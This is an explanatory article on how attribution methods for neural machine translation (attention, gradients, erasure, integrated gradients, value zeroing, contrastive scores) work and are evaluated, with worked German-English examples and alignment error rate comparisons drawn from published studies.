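# Evaluating explanation methods for neural machine translation

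## What an explanation of a machine translation is, and what makes one good

A neural machine translation system is an artificial neural network that has learned to translate from large collections of sentences paired with their translations. It has many millions of numerical parameters, and a person cannot tell from inspecting them why it produced a particular word. An attribution method tries to explain an output word by giving each input word a score for its contribution to it. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Neural Machine Translation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2020) want such scores to help them understand, debug and eventually improve translation models.

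Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* that two methods can give different explanations of the same prediction because they rest on different assumptions about how a network encodes and uses information. Anyone who wants to rely on one method needs to define what makes a method better and then find a way to compare them.

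### One word at a time

Both of those studies concern encoder-decoder models, although general-purpose language models now translate too. The encoder turns each word of the source sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that also reflects the words around it. The decoder then produces the translation from left to right. At each step, it computes a probability for every word in the model's vocabulary from the encoder's vectors, which it weighs through a component called cross-attention, and from the target prefix, the part of the translation already produced. In the simplest procedure, the decoder adds the most probable word to the prefix and repeats the step until it produces an end-of-sentence symbol.

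Take the German clause *ich glaube aber auch*, word for word "I believe but also". It opens a longer sentence in the textbook chapter *Statistical Machine Translation* (2017), which lists the probabilities that a real German-English model computed while translating the whole sentence. The first four steps went like this:

| Step | Target prefix | Most probable next word | Some of the alternatives |
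|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (empty) | but, 42.1% | however, 25.3%; I, 20.4% |
| 2 | but | I, 80.4% | also, 6.0% |
| 3 | but I | also, 85.2% | think, 4.2%; believe, 2.9% |
| 4 | but I also | believe, 68.4% | think, 28.6% |

Write x for the source sentence, y for the translation, y_t for its word number t and y_<t for the prefix before that word. The probability of the whole translation is then the product of the probabilities at the single steps:

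P(y|x) = ∏ P(y_t | y_<t, x)

For *but I also believe* as an opening, that gives 0.421 × 0.804 × 0.852 × 0.684, or about 0.20.

### The attribution map

An explanation of *believe* at step 4 is a column of scores, one for each source word. The columns for all four steps, side by side, make up an attribution map. The map below shows what this would look like for the example, using made-up numbers.

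| | but | I | also | believe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ich | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| glaube | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| aber | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| auch | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

Each column shows how much each source word contributed to one target word. For example, *glaube* contributes most to *believe*, and *ich* contributes a little. Each row shows how much one source word contributed to each target word, with *aber* contributing a lot to *but* and a little to *also*. Each column here adds up to 1, so every score is a share of its column's total. The rows have no fixed total, and comparing scores along a row is safe only if the method puts all columns on the same scale. This common scale is easily lost. Nourbakhsh and colleagues, for instance, rescale each column separately so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. Every target word then has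 a source word with a score of 1, even a target word that the source hardly influenced.

Maps of this kind go back to *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014), which plotted a model's attention weights as a grid with one row per target word. The maps were a by-product, since the aim, according to the lecture notes *Natural Language Understanding with Distributed Representation* (2015), was a model that predicts well, whether or not anyone could interpret it. The notes suggest drawing the table of weights as a grey-scale image.

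A fuller map also has rows for the words of the prefix, with blanks where a word had not yet been generated. In the example, *but* could contribute to *I*, *also* and *believe*, though not to itself.

### Why a translation is harder to explain than a classification

A program that sorts film reviews into positive and negative makes one decision per review, so one list of word scores can explain it. A translation model makes a decision for every word it produces. In *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020) used sentences with 20 source and 23 target tokens, among others (a token is a word or a piece of one). A full explanation of one such translation needs 460 scores for the source and 253 for the prefix, the target tokens already produced at each step. Computing time also grows with the number of decisions.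 Li and colleagues note that gradient-based methods, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each word, need a separate calculation for every target word, whereas training needs one per sentence.

The range of possible answers is also much wider. The two German-English data sets in the experiments of Li and colleagues had target vocabularies of 8,876 and 22,568 entries, and many entries in any such vocabulary are near-equivalents. When deleting a word flips a review classifier from positive to negative, the word clearly mattered. But at step 4 of the translation, *think* was a likely alternative to *believe*. If deleting *auch* from the source made the model switch between them, the meaning of the translation would hardly change, and it is not obvious how much weight a test should give that switch.

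The prediction also depends on the prefix. Between steps 3 and 4, the probability of *believe* rose from 2.9% to 68.4%, although the source sentence stayed the same and the prefix gained only one English word. Voita and colleagues measured the prefix's influence with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score of the predicted word back through the network layer by layer and keeps the total constant, so that the shares of source and prefix add up to 1. For the first word, the source's share is 1 because no prefix exists yet. In their English-French model, averaged over 1,000 sentence pairs, the source's share shrank as the translation went on and fell sharply at the end-of-sentence symbol. When they replaced the prefix with unrelated text, even a single token, the source's share dropped at every position. These shares come from an attribution method, so they are only as good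 as that method. The rise in the probability of *believe* can be seen without such a method, but a map with only source rows would leave it out.

Which translation the map explains also matters. Researchers can score the words the model would choose, or feed it a human translation and score those words instead. One model in the literature produced *Mr* where the human translator had written *Commissioner*, so an explanation of *Commissioner* concerns a word the model did not pick.

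### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation can be good in two senses, and Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often conflate them. Plausibility is "how convincing the interpretation is to humans". Faithfulness is "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still uses this distinction unchanged. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) stresses that a model can reach the right answer by a route quite different from the one in the explanation, so an explanation can be correct about the task without being faithful.

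The illustrative map above is plausible because anyone who knows German and English would have drawn something close to it. A real example of a plausible explanation with no claim to faithfulness is the output of fast-align, a program that links source and target words that translate each other. It uses the two sentences and statistics on other sentence pairs, but not the translation model. It would produce the same links if a human had written *but I also believe*. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* cites earlier work for the principle that a method explains nothing about a model if its output stays the same when the model's parameters are random. Fast-align fails this requirement because its links for a given pair of sentences do not depend on the model's parameters.

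*Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) compared the attention weights of six translation models with the word links produced by fast-align. For five language pairs, the source word with the highest attention matched fast-align's link for between 72.5% and 78.0% of the words. For German-English the figure was 14.9%. In the paper's German-English example, the attention was one position away from the expected word throughout, although the translations were good. Each encoder vector carried information about the whole sentence, so the neighbouring vector may well have held what the decoder needed. The comparison shows that links which look right to a reader can be a poor guide to where a model's attention weights fall, but it doesn't prove that those weights were the true explanation.

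*Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2021) gives an example of the reverse case, an explanation that looks wrong but reflects what happened. A German-English model translated a greeting beginning *Herr Kommissar, liebe Kolleginnen und Kollegen*. For the word *gentlemen*, the cross-attention put much of its weight on tokens that end the source sentence, such as the full stop. A translator would not explain *gentlemen* by pointing to a full stop. But the network had shrunk the vector it takes from one of these closing tokens almost to zero, so attending to that token brought in almost nothing from the source. The model was relying on the prefix, above all on *ladies*. The same pattern held across the test set, where 49.1% of adpositions (words such as *by* and *for*, which depend heavily on context) gave most of their attention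 to the closing tokens, compared with 6.8% of numbers.

The map in this example is faithful only for a reader who knows that weight on the closing tokens means the source contributed little. A reader who takes the map literally would wrongly conclude that the full stop caused *gentlemen*.

Confusing the two qualities does the most harm when someone acts on the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, so the system would score well on a test of usefulness, even though none of its highlights had anything to do with how the model reached its answer.

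### Why every test uses a stand-in

Every number in a model's computation is open to inspection, but nobody can observe the model's reasons in the form that an attribution map requires, as one score per word. People cannot supply those scores either. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to judge an explanation of it, they would not need the explanation. *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022) gives the more practical reason that no one can say precisely what weight a given pair of words deserves. A bilingual reader will agree that *glaube* matters most for *believe*, but cannot know whether its share should be 0.70 or 0.55.

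Researchers therefore test for properties that a faithful explanation ought to have, and Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions underlying these tests. The first is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. The second is that a model reasons similarly when it makes similar decisions on similar inputs. The third is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse all three, and the third fits translation badly. To translate *the man* into *l'homme*, a model has to choose among *le*, *la*, *les* and *l'*, and *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* notes that this choice depends on the word after *the*. The two English words jointly determine the French article, so it is hard to say how credit should be divided between them.

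Since any explanation simplifies the computation it describes, some inputs will always expose a gap. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that one counterexample should not condemn a method, and they ask instead how faithful it is, for which models and on which kinds of input. That seems right, though it makes the choice of test matter more, because the test now has to measure a degree. For translation, researchers have used these stand-ins:

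- They compare the source words that a method scores highest with word alignments, the links that people have marked between words that translate each other.
- In a perturbation test they remove or change the words that the explanation ranks high and measure how much the model's output changes.
- They train a proxy model to imitate the translation model from the top-scored words alone, and see how well it predicts the next word.
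- They train a student model from scratch with another model's attribution maps as extra input, and see how much its translations improve.
- They ask people which words decided a translation and check whether the method picks out the same ones.
- They check whether the scores help to find words that annotators have marked as mistranslated.
- They compare the scores with model-internal signals, quantities read off the model's own run, such as the probability it gave to each word.

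Under Jacovi and Goldberg's guidelines, any test that relies on human judgement or human-made correct answers measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, because an explanation has to account for a model's wrong translations as well as its right ones. Tests that use only the model's behaviour aim to measure faithfulness, and each needs an argument that what it measures results from how the model actually produces its translations.

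The results repeatedly use BLEU, which scores a translation by how many of its words and short word sequences also occur in a human reference translation. Scores usually range from 0 to 100, and higher is better. BLEU compares only wording, so *but I also think* loses points if the reference has *believe* instead of *think*.

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the words it should predict. Lower is better, and 1 is perfect. For the four words *but I also believe*, it is about 1.5, which is roughly as uncertain as choosing among one and a half equally likely words at each step.

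## How attribution methods score words

In the formulas for attribution methods, c is the context (the source sentence and the target prefix) and y is the output word that the method explains. At step 4 of the German example, y is *believe* and P(y|c) is 68.4%. Each context word enters the network as an embedding, a vector w that the model learned for that word in training.

Most methods either calculate how the output would respond to a small change in the word w, or remove something and record how the output changes. Attention weights require neither step because the model already computes them when it translates.

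### Attention weights

At each step the decoder forms a vector called a query, and every source position has a vector called a key. The dot product of the query q with the key k_i measures how well the two match. A function called softmax then turns the matches into positive weights that add up to 1:

α_i = exp(q·k_i / √d) / Σ_j exp(q·k_j / √d)

Here d is the length of the vectors. If three source positions have scaled matches of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Every source position also has a value vector, which holds the content it passes on, and the decoder adds these vectors up in proportion to the weights. When cross-attention is used as an attribution method, the score of source word i is its weight α_i.

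The Transformer, the network design behind most of the models discussed here, repeats this calculation in several layers, each with several parallel units called heads. The Marian translation models that Nourbakhsh and colleagues examined have six decoder layers with eight heads each, which gives 48 cross-attention weights for every pair of source and target tokens. Nourbakhsh and colleagues average all 48. Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019), in *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*, average only the heads of the last layer. He, Tu and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding Neural Machine Translation with Word Importance*, also take their attention scores from the last layer. All three papers call the result "attention", though the numbers can differ a good deal.

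Li and colleagues score the words of the prefix with the decoder's self-attention weights, which measure how much a target position attends to the target positions before it. The self-attention weights and the cross-attention weights each add up to 1, so the two sets together can't show whether the source or the prefix mattered more.

Ding and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the model computes its attention weights before it chooses a word. At step 1 of the German example, the decoder could have chosen *I* instead of *but*. *But* corresponds to *aber*, and *I* to *ich*, yet the attention weights at step 1 are the same whichever word the decoder chooses. Explaining a particular output word therefore requires a method whose formula contains that word.

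### Gradients

A gradient shows how fast the probability of y changes when the embedding of one word changes slightly:

g(w, y) = ∂P(y|c) / ∂w

An embedding has hundreds of entries (256 in the smaller models of Li and colleagues), and the gradient has one entry for each of them. The gradient norm, which many papers call saliency, reduces these to a single score that reflects their size and ignores their signs:

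φ(w) = ‖g(w, y)‖

A high score means some small change to the word's embedding would change the probability a lot. It does not show whether the word raised or lowered the probability.

Gradient times input multiplies each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the embedding and adds up the products, signs included:

φ(w) = g(w, y) · w

Li and colleagues call g · w the weighted gradient, where w is the word's embedding and g is the gradient of the probability with respect to w. Ding and colleagues, who introduced this score for translation, derive it by multiplying w by a variable z that is 1 when the word is present and 0 when it is absent. By the chain rule, the derivative of the probability with respect to z is g · w. The score therefore estimates how the word's presence affects the probability, whereas the gradient norm covers changes to the embedding in any direction.

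A word might have the embedding (2, −1) and the gradient (0.1, 0.3). Its gradient norm, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, is 0.4, which may well be the highest in the sentence. Gradient times input gives 2 × 0.1 + (−1) × 0.3 = −0.1, so by that measure the word slightly lowered the probability.

Ding and colleagues also note that if a word occurs twice in the source sentence, the program has to make a separate copy of its embedding for each occurrence. Otherwise it merges the two gradients, and neither occurrence gets its own score.

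### Prediction difference

The most direct way to find out whether a word matters is to take it away. Li and colleagues define the prediction difference as

φ(w) = P(y|c) − P(y|c without w)

A source word's score is how much the probability of a translated word drops when the source word's embedding is replaced with zeros. This removes the source word but keeps the other words in their places. If removing *glaube* lowered the probability of *believe* from 68.4% to 10%, the score of *glaube* would be 0.584. If the probability rose instead, the score would be negative. Other papers call the same idea erasure or occlusion.

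Gradient times input approximates this quantity by assuming that the slope at the word's actual embedding stays the same all the way down to zero. Yin and Neubig (2022) point out in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* that erasure measures the change directly while gradients approximate it, but erasure usually takes more computation. With 20 source tokens and 10 prefix tokens, explaining one target word by erasure takes 30 extra runs of the model, while gradient times input needs a single gradient calculation.

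### Integrated gradients

The slope can change a great deal between a blank embedding and the real one. Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the slope over the whole route. The user picks a baseline c′, a context that is meant to carry no information, and moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real context:

φ(w) = (w − w′) · ∫₀¹ ∂P(y | c′ + α(c − c′)) / ∂w dα

Here w′ is the word's embedding in the baseline, and α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the real context). He et al. applied this to the source words of translations, using a sentence of the same length made up of zero embeddings as the baseline. The integral can't be solved exactly for a large network, so they summed the gradients along 300 small steps, which worked fairly well in their preliminary experiments. This requires about 300 gradient calculations for every target word.

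One of their maps shows the English sentence *It has always taken place.* and its French translation *Elle a toujours eu lieu.* These are three of its columns:

| | a | toujours | eu |
|---|---|---|---|
| It | −0.20 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| has | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| always | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.05 |
| taken | 0.10 | −0.01 | 0.24 |
| place | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.42 |
| . | 0.01 | 0.06 | −0.08 |

According to the map, *It* made the French verb form *a* less probable. *Place* contributed more to *eu* than *taken* did, which is reasonable because the fixed expressions *take place* and *avoir lieu* translate each other as a whole.

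Each column adds up to the probability of the target word given the real source sentence minus its probability given the blank one, apart from the error of the 300-step sum. The column for *toujours* adds up to 0.87, so the source sentence raised the word's probability by about 87 percentage points. Scores from the gradient norm and the prediction difference do not add up in this way.

The related methods DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP also need a baseline. DeepLIFT compares the network's activity on the real input with its activity on the baseline, and passes the differences back layer by layer so that the scores add up to the difference in output. GradientSHAP adds a little noise to the input, draws a baseline at random from a set, and computes the gradient at a random point between the two. It then averages over many such draws.

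### Two rankings of the same three words

These methods can rank the same words in opposite orders even when the model is simple enough to write down in full. Suppose that a model's score S for a plural target word depends on three source words:

S = min(1, x₁ + x₂) + 0.2·x₃

Each x is 1 when the word is present and 0 when it is absent. Words 1 and 2 both mark the plural, as *two* and *houses* do in English. The first term cannot exceed 1, so one marker is enough. Word 3 separately adds a little support, so S is 1.2 when all three words are present.

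The sum x₁ + x₂ is 2, far above the cap, so a small change to either marker leaves the first term at 1. Both markers therefore get a gradient of 0, and word 3 gets 0.2. Multiplying the gradients by the inputs doesn't change these scores, since every input is 1.

Deleting one word at a time gives the same scores. Deleting either word 1 or word 2 leaves the first term at 1 because the other word is still present. Only deleting word 3 lowers S, by 0.2.

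Integrated gradients, with a baseline of 0, raises all three inputs together from 0 to 1. In the first half of the path, x₁ + x₂ is below 1 and each marker has a slope of 1. In the second half, the cap applies and the slope is 0. Each marker's average slope is therefore 0.5.

| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Deleting one word | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
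| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Word 3 is the most important in the first two rows and the least important in the last. The rankings differ because the first two methods measure how much S depends on each word alone, while integrated gradients divides all of S among the words. None of the methods is wrong, since removing one plural marker would leave S unchanged, but removing both would lower it from 1.2 to 0.2.

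A test can therefore favour either ranking, depending on how many words it removes. Removing only the top-ranked word lowers S by 0.2 under the gradient ranking and by 0 under the ranking from integrated gradients. If the test removes the top two words, the drops are 0.2 and 1.0, respectively.

Ding and colleagues describe the same problem, which they call saturation, in real translation models. When a model fits its data almost perfectly, the gradient for a word can fall to zero even though the word still matters. They address this with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many runs, each with random noise added to the embeddings. Whether this helps depends on the amount of noise. In the three-word example, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 gives each plural marker an average gradient of about 0.08, still below word 3. A standard deviation of 1 gives about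 0.24, which ranks the markers highest.

### Scores from inside the network

Value zeroing leaves every word in place and blocks what one of them passes on. The documentation page Inseq's *Attribution Methods* describes two steps. The program first sets the value vector of one token j to zero in a given layer. It then compares the hidden vector h_i that the layer now produces at position i with the one it produced before. Nourbakhsh and colleagues use the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

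φ(j) = 1 − cos(h_i with j zeroed, h_i)

If the vector still points in the same direction, the cosine is 1 and the score is 0. The queries and keys stay fixed, so the attention weights in that layer do too. In an encoder-decoder model, applying the procedure to the cross-attention gives a score for each source token at each target position. Every layer has its own set of scores, and Nourbakhsh and colleagues average them across layers.

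Value zeroing should avoid one weakness of attention weights. In the earlier example of *gentlemen*, the model put much of its cross-attention on a closing token whose vector it had shrunk almost to zero. Setting such a vector to zero changes hardly anything, so the token should get a low score despite its large attention weight. But the method compares hidden vectors without using probabilities, so a change that later layers cancel out would still count. Like attention, it gives *but* and *I* the same scores at step 1, because its formula does not include the output word.

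Layer gradient times activation applies gradient times input to the vectors of a hidden layer instead of the embeddings. Nourbakhsh and colleagues chose the last encoder layer because the decoder uses that layer's vectors. Each score then belongs to a position in the sentence, and by the last layer the vector at the position of *glaube* also holds information about the words around it, so a high score there is weaker evidence that *glaube* itself mattered.

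### Why one word and not another

When a model outputs *believe*, it selects a verb, the present tense, and *believe* instead of *think*. An ordinary attribution map mixes the evidence for all three choices. Contrastive attribution separates this evidence by explaining why the model produced the word y instead of a foil f, which is an alternative picked by the user.

Yin and Neubig adapt three existing methods by replacing the model's output for y with the difference between its outputs for y and f. Writing q for that output, which may be a probability or the raw score that the model later converts into one, contrastive gradient times input is

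φ(w) = ∂[q(y|c) − q(f|c)] / ∂w · w

The contrastive gradient norm takes the norm of the same gradient. Contrastive erasure is the drop for y minus the drop for f:

φ(w) = [q(y|c) − q(y|c without w)] − [q(f|c) − q(f|c without w)]

Suppose that removing *glaube* lowered the raw score of *believe* by 5.0 and that of *think* by 4.8. An ordinary explanation of *believe* would give *glaube* a score of 5.0. An explanation with *think* as the foil would give it only 0.2, because *glaube* supports both verbs almost equally and hardly explains the choice between them.

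Yin and Neubig's main example is the English prompt *Can you stop the dog from*, which a language model continued with *barking*. Ordinary gradient times input usually gives the highest score to the word just before the prediction, here *from*, which explains why an *-ing* form follows. When the method instead scores words by how they affect the choice of *barking* over a foil, *crying*, the word *dog* stands out.

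They also tried the method on an English-French translation model. In *I ordered a new vase and it arrived today*, the model translated *it* as the masculine *il*. The ordinary explanation highlighted the English word *vase*. The explanation of why the model chose *il* rather than the feminine *elle* also highlighted *nouveau vase* in the French prefix, where the adjective shows that *vase* is masculine. In another sentence, the model translated *your* as the formal *votre*. The ordinary explanation highlighted only English words, none of which indicate formality, while the contrast with the informal *ton* also highlighted *Vous* and *pouvez* in the French prefix.

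These are two of five hand-picked translations. Yin and Neubig took their measurements on two English language models, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, using sentences in which a known word decides the grammar. They ranked the input words by score and averaged 1 divided by the rank of the deciding word, so a perfect result is 1. For GPT-2, adding a foil to erasure raised the average from 0.764 to 0.964 when a reflexive pronoun had to match a person's gender, but lowered it from 0.604 to 0.363 when a noun had to match a *this* or *those* directly before it. The benefit of contrast tended to grow with the distance between the deciding word and the prediction, which makes sense if ordinary explanations favour the nearest word. Yin and Neubig determined the deciding words from grammar rules, so the averages measure plausibility.

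Contrast works with any method whose formula contains the output, such as gradients, integrated gradients and prediction difference. It does not work with attention weights or value zeroing, because their formulas have no output term to replace.

### Choices that a method's name leaves open

Two researchers can both report "gradient times input" and mean different quantities. The first choice is how to turn the entries for one word into a single score. The L1 norm adds up their absolute values. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. A signed sum keeps the minus signs. Take two words with the entries (3, 0) and (2, −2):

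| | Word A: (3, 0) | Word B: (2, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| L1 norm | 3 | 4 |
| L2 norm | 3 | 2.83 |
| Signed sum | 3 | 0 |

Word B ranks first under the L1 norm and second under the other two, and the signed sum gives it no importance. Li and colleagues use the L1 norm for the gradient norm and a signed sum for gradient times input. Nourbakhsh and colleagues use the L2 norm for every gradient-based method, so their version of gradient times input can't be negative. For the same reason, their scores from integrated gradients and DeepLIFT no longer add up to the difference in output, a property that was a main attraction of both methods.

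Losing the sign can make a map hard to read. In an example from *Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023), a model translated *The teacher loses her job* into Dutch and wrongly used *zijn* (his). *Her* got the highest score of any source word for *zijn*, 0.21, while *teacher* got 0.03. It seems likely that *her* made *zijn* less probable and that something else outweighed this effect, but a map with only positive scores cannot show that.

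The user also has to choose the baseline. If the three-word example starts from 0.5 for every input instead of 0, x₁ + x₂ never falls below 1 along the route. Integrated gradients then gives the words scores of 0, 0 and 0.1, the same ranking as the plain gradient. The usual baseline for embeddings is a vector of zeros, but a given model may not treat it as the absence of a word.

Translation models also split rare words into pieces, so a word-level map has to merge the pieces' scores. Suppose a word has two pieces that score 0.3 each, and its neighbour is a single piece that scores 0.4. Adding the scores ranks the split word first with 0.6, while averaging them ranks it second with 0.3. Sums favour long and rare words only because the model splits them into more pieces.

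Methods that use the output also require choosing which output to explain. Li and colleagues and He and colleagues use the probability of the word. The log probability gives the same order within a column for the gradient norm, gradient times input and prediction difference, but it changes the scale from one column to the next. Using the raw score, before it is converted to a probability, can change the order as well. For example, a source word might raise the raw score of *believe* but raise that of *think* even more, so the probability of *believe* could fall.

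Researchers sometimes make these choices by trying several options and keeping the one that performs best. Nourbakhsh et al. report that the L2 norm always gave better results than averaging the entries. He et al. combined attention weights over the output words by taking the maximum because that performed better. This gives each method a fair chance, but it also fits the method to the test, so the resulting ranking may not carry over to a different test.

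### Inseq

Recent comparisons have mostly dealt with the variety of implementations by using a single library. Sarti and colleagues released Inseq, a Python library for models that generate text, in 2023. The user names a model and a method, and the library produces a translation or takes one from the user, then computes the scores for each output token in turn. Separate functions merge word pieces and reduce each vector to one number. The first version offered the gradient-based methods, attention weights and occlusion, among others. *Democratizing Advanced Attribution Analyses of Generative Language Models with the Inseq Toolkit* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2024) lists value zeroing among the additions.

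Nourbakhsh and colleagues extracted the maps for all eight of their methods with Inseq. *Quantifying the Overlap* (Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and Schommer, 2025), an earlier study from the same group, used Inseq for saliency, attention and value zeroing. Shared code removes accidental differences between implementations, but the library's defaults can still matter. The 2023 paper recommends including the target prefix in most cases, but Inseq leaves it out unless the user asks for it, so a default map has only source rows.

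The choice of method also affected the result of Inseq's own demonstration. Sarti and colleagues had a model translate 49 Turkish sentences of the form *O bir* plus an occupation, in which the pronoun *o* has no gender. The model wrote *she* in only 5 of them. The researchers then tested whether the occupation word got a higher score for the English pronoun when the occupation's US workforce was further from an even split of men and women. The rank correlation was 0.25 with the gradient norm and 0.22 with gradient times input, both statistically significant. With integrated gradients it was 0.09 and not significant, so a researcher using only that method would have found no clear link between stereotypes and the model's use of the occupation word. Inseq can't show which of the three results is right because, as Sarti and colleagues state, it has no built-in measure of faithfulness or plausibility.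 They advise users to validate results case by case.

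## Word alignments as the reference

The oldest way to judge an attribution map is to check whether it links the words that a bilingual reader would link. In 2014, *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* did this by inspecting examples, and described the links in its attention maps as "linguistically plausible". Later researchers compared maps with word alignments marked by hand and measured the mismatch as the alignment error rate (AER).

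### From human links to an error rate

To make a word alignment, annotators read a sentence and its translation and mark the words that translate each other. In *Das Haus gefällt mir* ("the house pleases me") and its translation *I like the house*, everyone would link *Haus* to *house*. The link between *mir* and *I* is less clear, because *mir* means "to me" and matches *I* only because the translation makes the speaker the subject. Annotators therefore mark links as sure if they consider them unambiguous, and as possible if a good alignment may include them or leave them out. They use possible links mostly for idioms, free translations and function words missing from one of the sentences. Every sure link also counts as possible.

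Typically, two people annotate each sentence pair. The set of sure links, S, keeps only those that both of them marked as sure, while the set of possible links, P, includes every link that either of them accepted. If A is the set of links that a method predicts, then

AER = 1 − (|A∩S| + |A∩P|) / (|A| + |S|)

where the bars stand for the number of links in a set. A method gets an AER of 0 if it finds every sure link and predicts nothing outside P.

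An attribution method produces scores, so researchers first have to turn its map into links. They usually take the source word with the highest score in each column. Here is a made-up map for the sentence about the house:

| | I | like | the | house |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Das | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Haus | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| gefällt | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| mir | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

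The highest scores link *I* to *mir*, *like* to *gefällt*, and both *the* and *house* to *Haus*. Suppose the annotators marked *Das*–*the*, *Haus*–*house* and *gefällt*–*like* as sure, and *mir*–*I* as possible. Of the four predicted links, two are in S and three are in P. There are three sure links, so the AER is 1 − (2 + 3)/(4 + 3), or 0.29. Papers usually report AER as a percentage.

The conversion discards much of the information in the scores. *Das* scores 0.35 for *the*, but the link goes to *Haus*, which scores 0.50, and the AER would be the same if *Das* had scored 0. Every target word also gets a link, even if it translates nothing in the source. If the method could have left *the* unlinked, the AER would have been 1 − 5/6, or 0.17. The rows for the target prefix are ignored because human alignments only connect the two languages.

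Fraser and Marcu (2007), in *Measuring Word Alignment Quality for Statistical Machine Translation*, found a flaw in the AER formula. They compared two sets of 100 predicted links, each scored against 100 sure links. In the first set, 50 links are sure and 50 are wrong. In the second, 25 are sure, 50 are only possible and 25 are wrong. Both sets have an AER of 0.5, although the second misses three quarters of the sure links. A program can therefore get a good AER by predicting only a few safe links. The French-English test set in their study had 4,376 sure links and 19,222 possible ones, so a doubtful guess had a fair chance of counting as correct. They recommended that researchers stop using AER and that annotators mark only sure links.

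This flaw is harder to exploit with an attribution map, because taking the maximum of each column fixes the number of links at one per target word. But many researchers also train a second model in the opposite direction and merge the links from both, so the number of links can vary. Merging often lowers the AER considerably. For the attention weights of a Transformer, Ding and colleagues report an AER of 53.4% from German to English, 58.6% from English to German and 42.3% after merging. The percentages below are for single directions unless otherwise noted.

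The text that people aligned also differs from the text that the model would write. People marked the links on human translations, so researchers usually explain the words of those translations, even when the model gives them a low probability. This is known as forced decoding. In free decoding, the model writes its own translation, which has no hand-marked links. Ding and colleagues thought hand-marked links for the model's own output would be the best reference but too expensive for their study, so they ran automatic alignment in both directions instead. They treated the links that both runs found as sure and the rest as possible.

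### Attention against the other methods

*Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* gave the first warning about attention when it reported the German-English mismatch with fast-align. The comparison used no human links. To check whether the right word had narrowly missed first place, the paper also added up all the attention that fell on fast-align's links. The total was between 59.7% and 65.0% for the other five language pairs but only 16.0% for German-English, so the right word was not even a close second there. The paper offered no intuitive explanation for the mismatch, which had also appeared with other training data.

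Xintong Li, Guanlin Li and colleagues (2019), in *On the Word Alignment from Neural Machine Translation*, tested a six-layer Transformer against human links. They compared attention with prediction difference. The AERs in per cent were:

| | Chinese to English | German to English |
|---|---|---|
| fast-align | 36.6 | 26.6 |
| Prediction difference | 41.8 | 42.8 |
| Attention, best layer | 45.2 | 54.0 |
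| Attention, average of layers | 56.4 | 74.6 |

Attention aligned words poorly even compared with a very simple baseline. Xintong Li and colleagues also aligned the German-English sentences using a statistic of how often two words occur together in translated sentence pairs. This gave an AER of 53.0%, slightly better than the model's best attention layer. Attention in the last layer had an AER of 94.0%.

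Replacing an embedding with zeros is an artificial way to remove a word, so a second version puts random words in its place and averages the results. With 50 random words per position, the AER for Chinese-English was 41.7%, practically the same as with zeros, but the method took much more computation.

Ding and colleagues tested gradients on three kinds of translation model: a convolutional network, which combines neighbouring words through sliding windows, a recurrent network called an LSTM, and a Transformer. These are their AERs for German to English:

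| | Convolutional | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 38.5 | 42.8 | 53.4 |
| Gradient norm | 39.0 | 41.0 | 51.1 |
| Gradient norm, SmoothGrad | 40.7 | 39.4 | 36.4 |
| Gradient times input | 33.1 | 47.5 | 77.7 |
| Gradient times input, SmoothGrad | 27.3 | 31.4 | 36.4 |

Fast-align had an AER of 28.4% on the same sentences, and the older program GIZA++ had 21.0%. SmoothGrad cut the AER of gradient times input on the Transformer by more than half. Averaging attention weights over noisy copies of the input didn't help, so the gain came from better gradients rather than smoothing itself. Ding and colleagues conclude that the Transformer's output is so nonlinear almost everywhere that the gradient at a single point is a poor guide to a word's effect. They chose the amount of noise using 30 sentences of the German-English test set, which gives the Transformer's SmoothGrad results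 a small advantage.

Readers can easily misread these results if they know only the name of the method. Ferrando (2021), in *Major Breakthroughs in... Interpretability in Neural Machine Translation (IV)*, an overview for a university blog, reports an AER of 36.4% for gradient times input. The method achieved that figure with SmoothGrad, and without SmoothGrad it did worse than any other method in the table.

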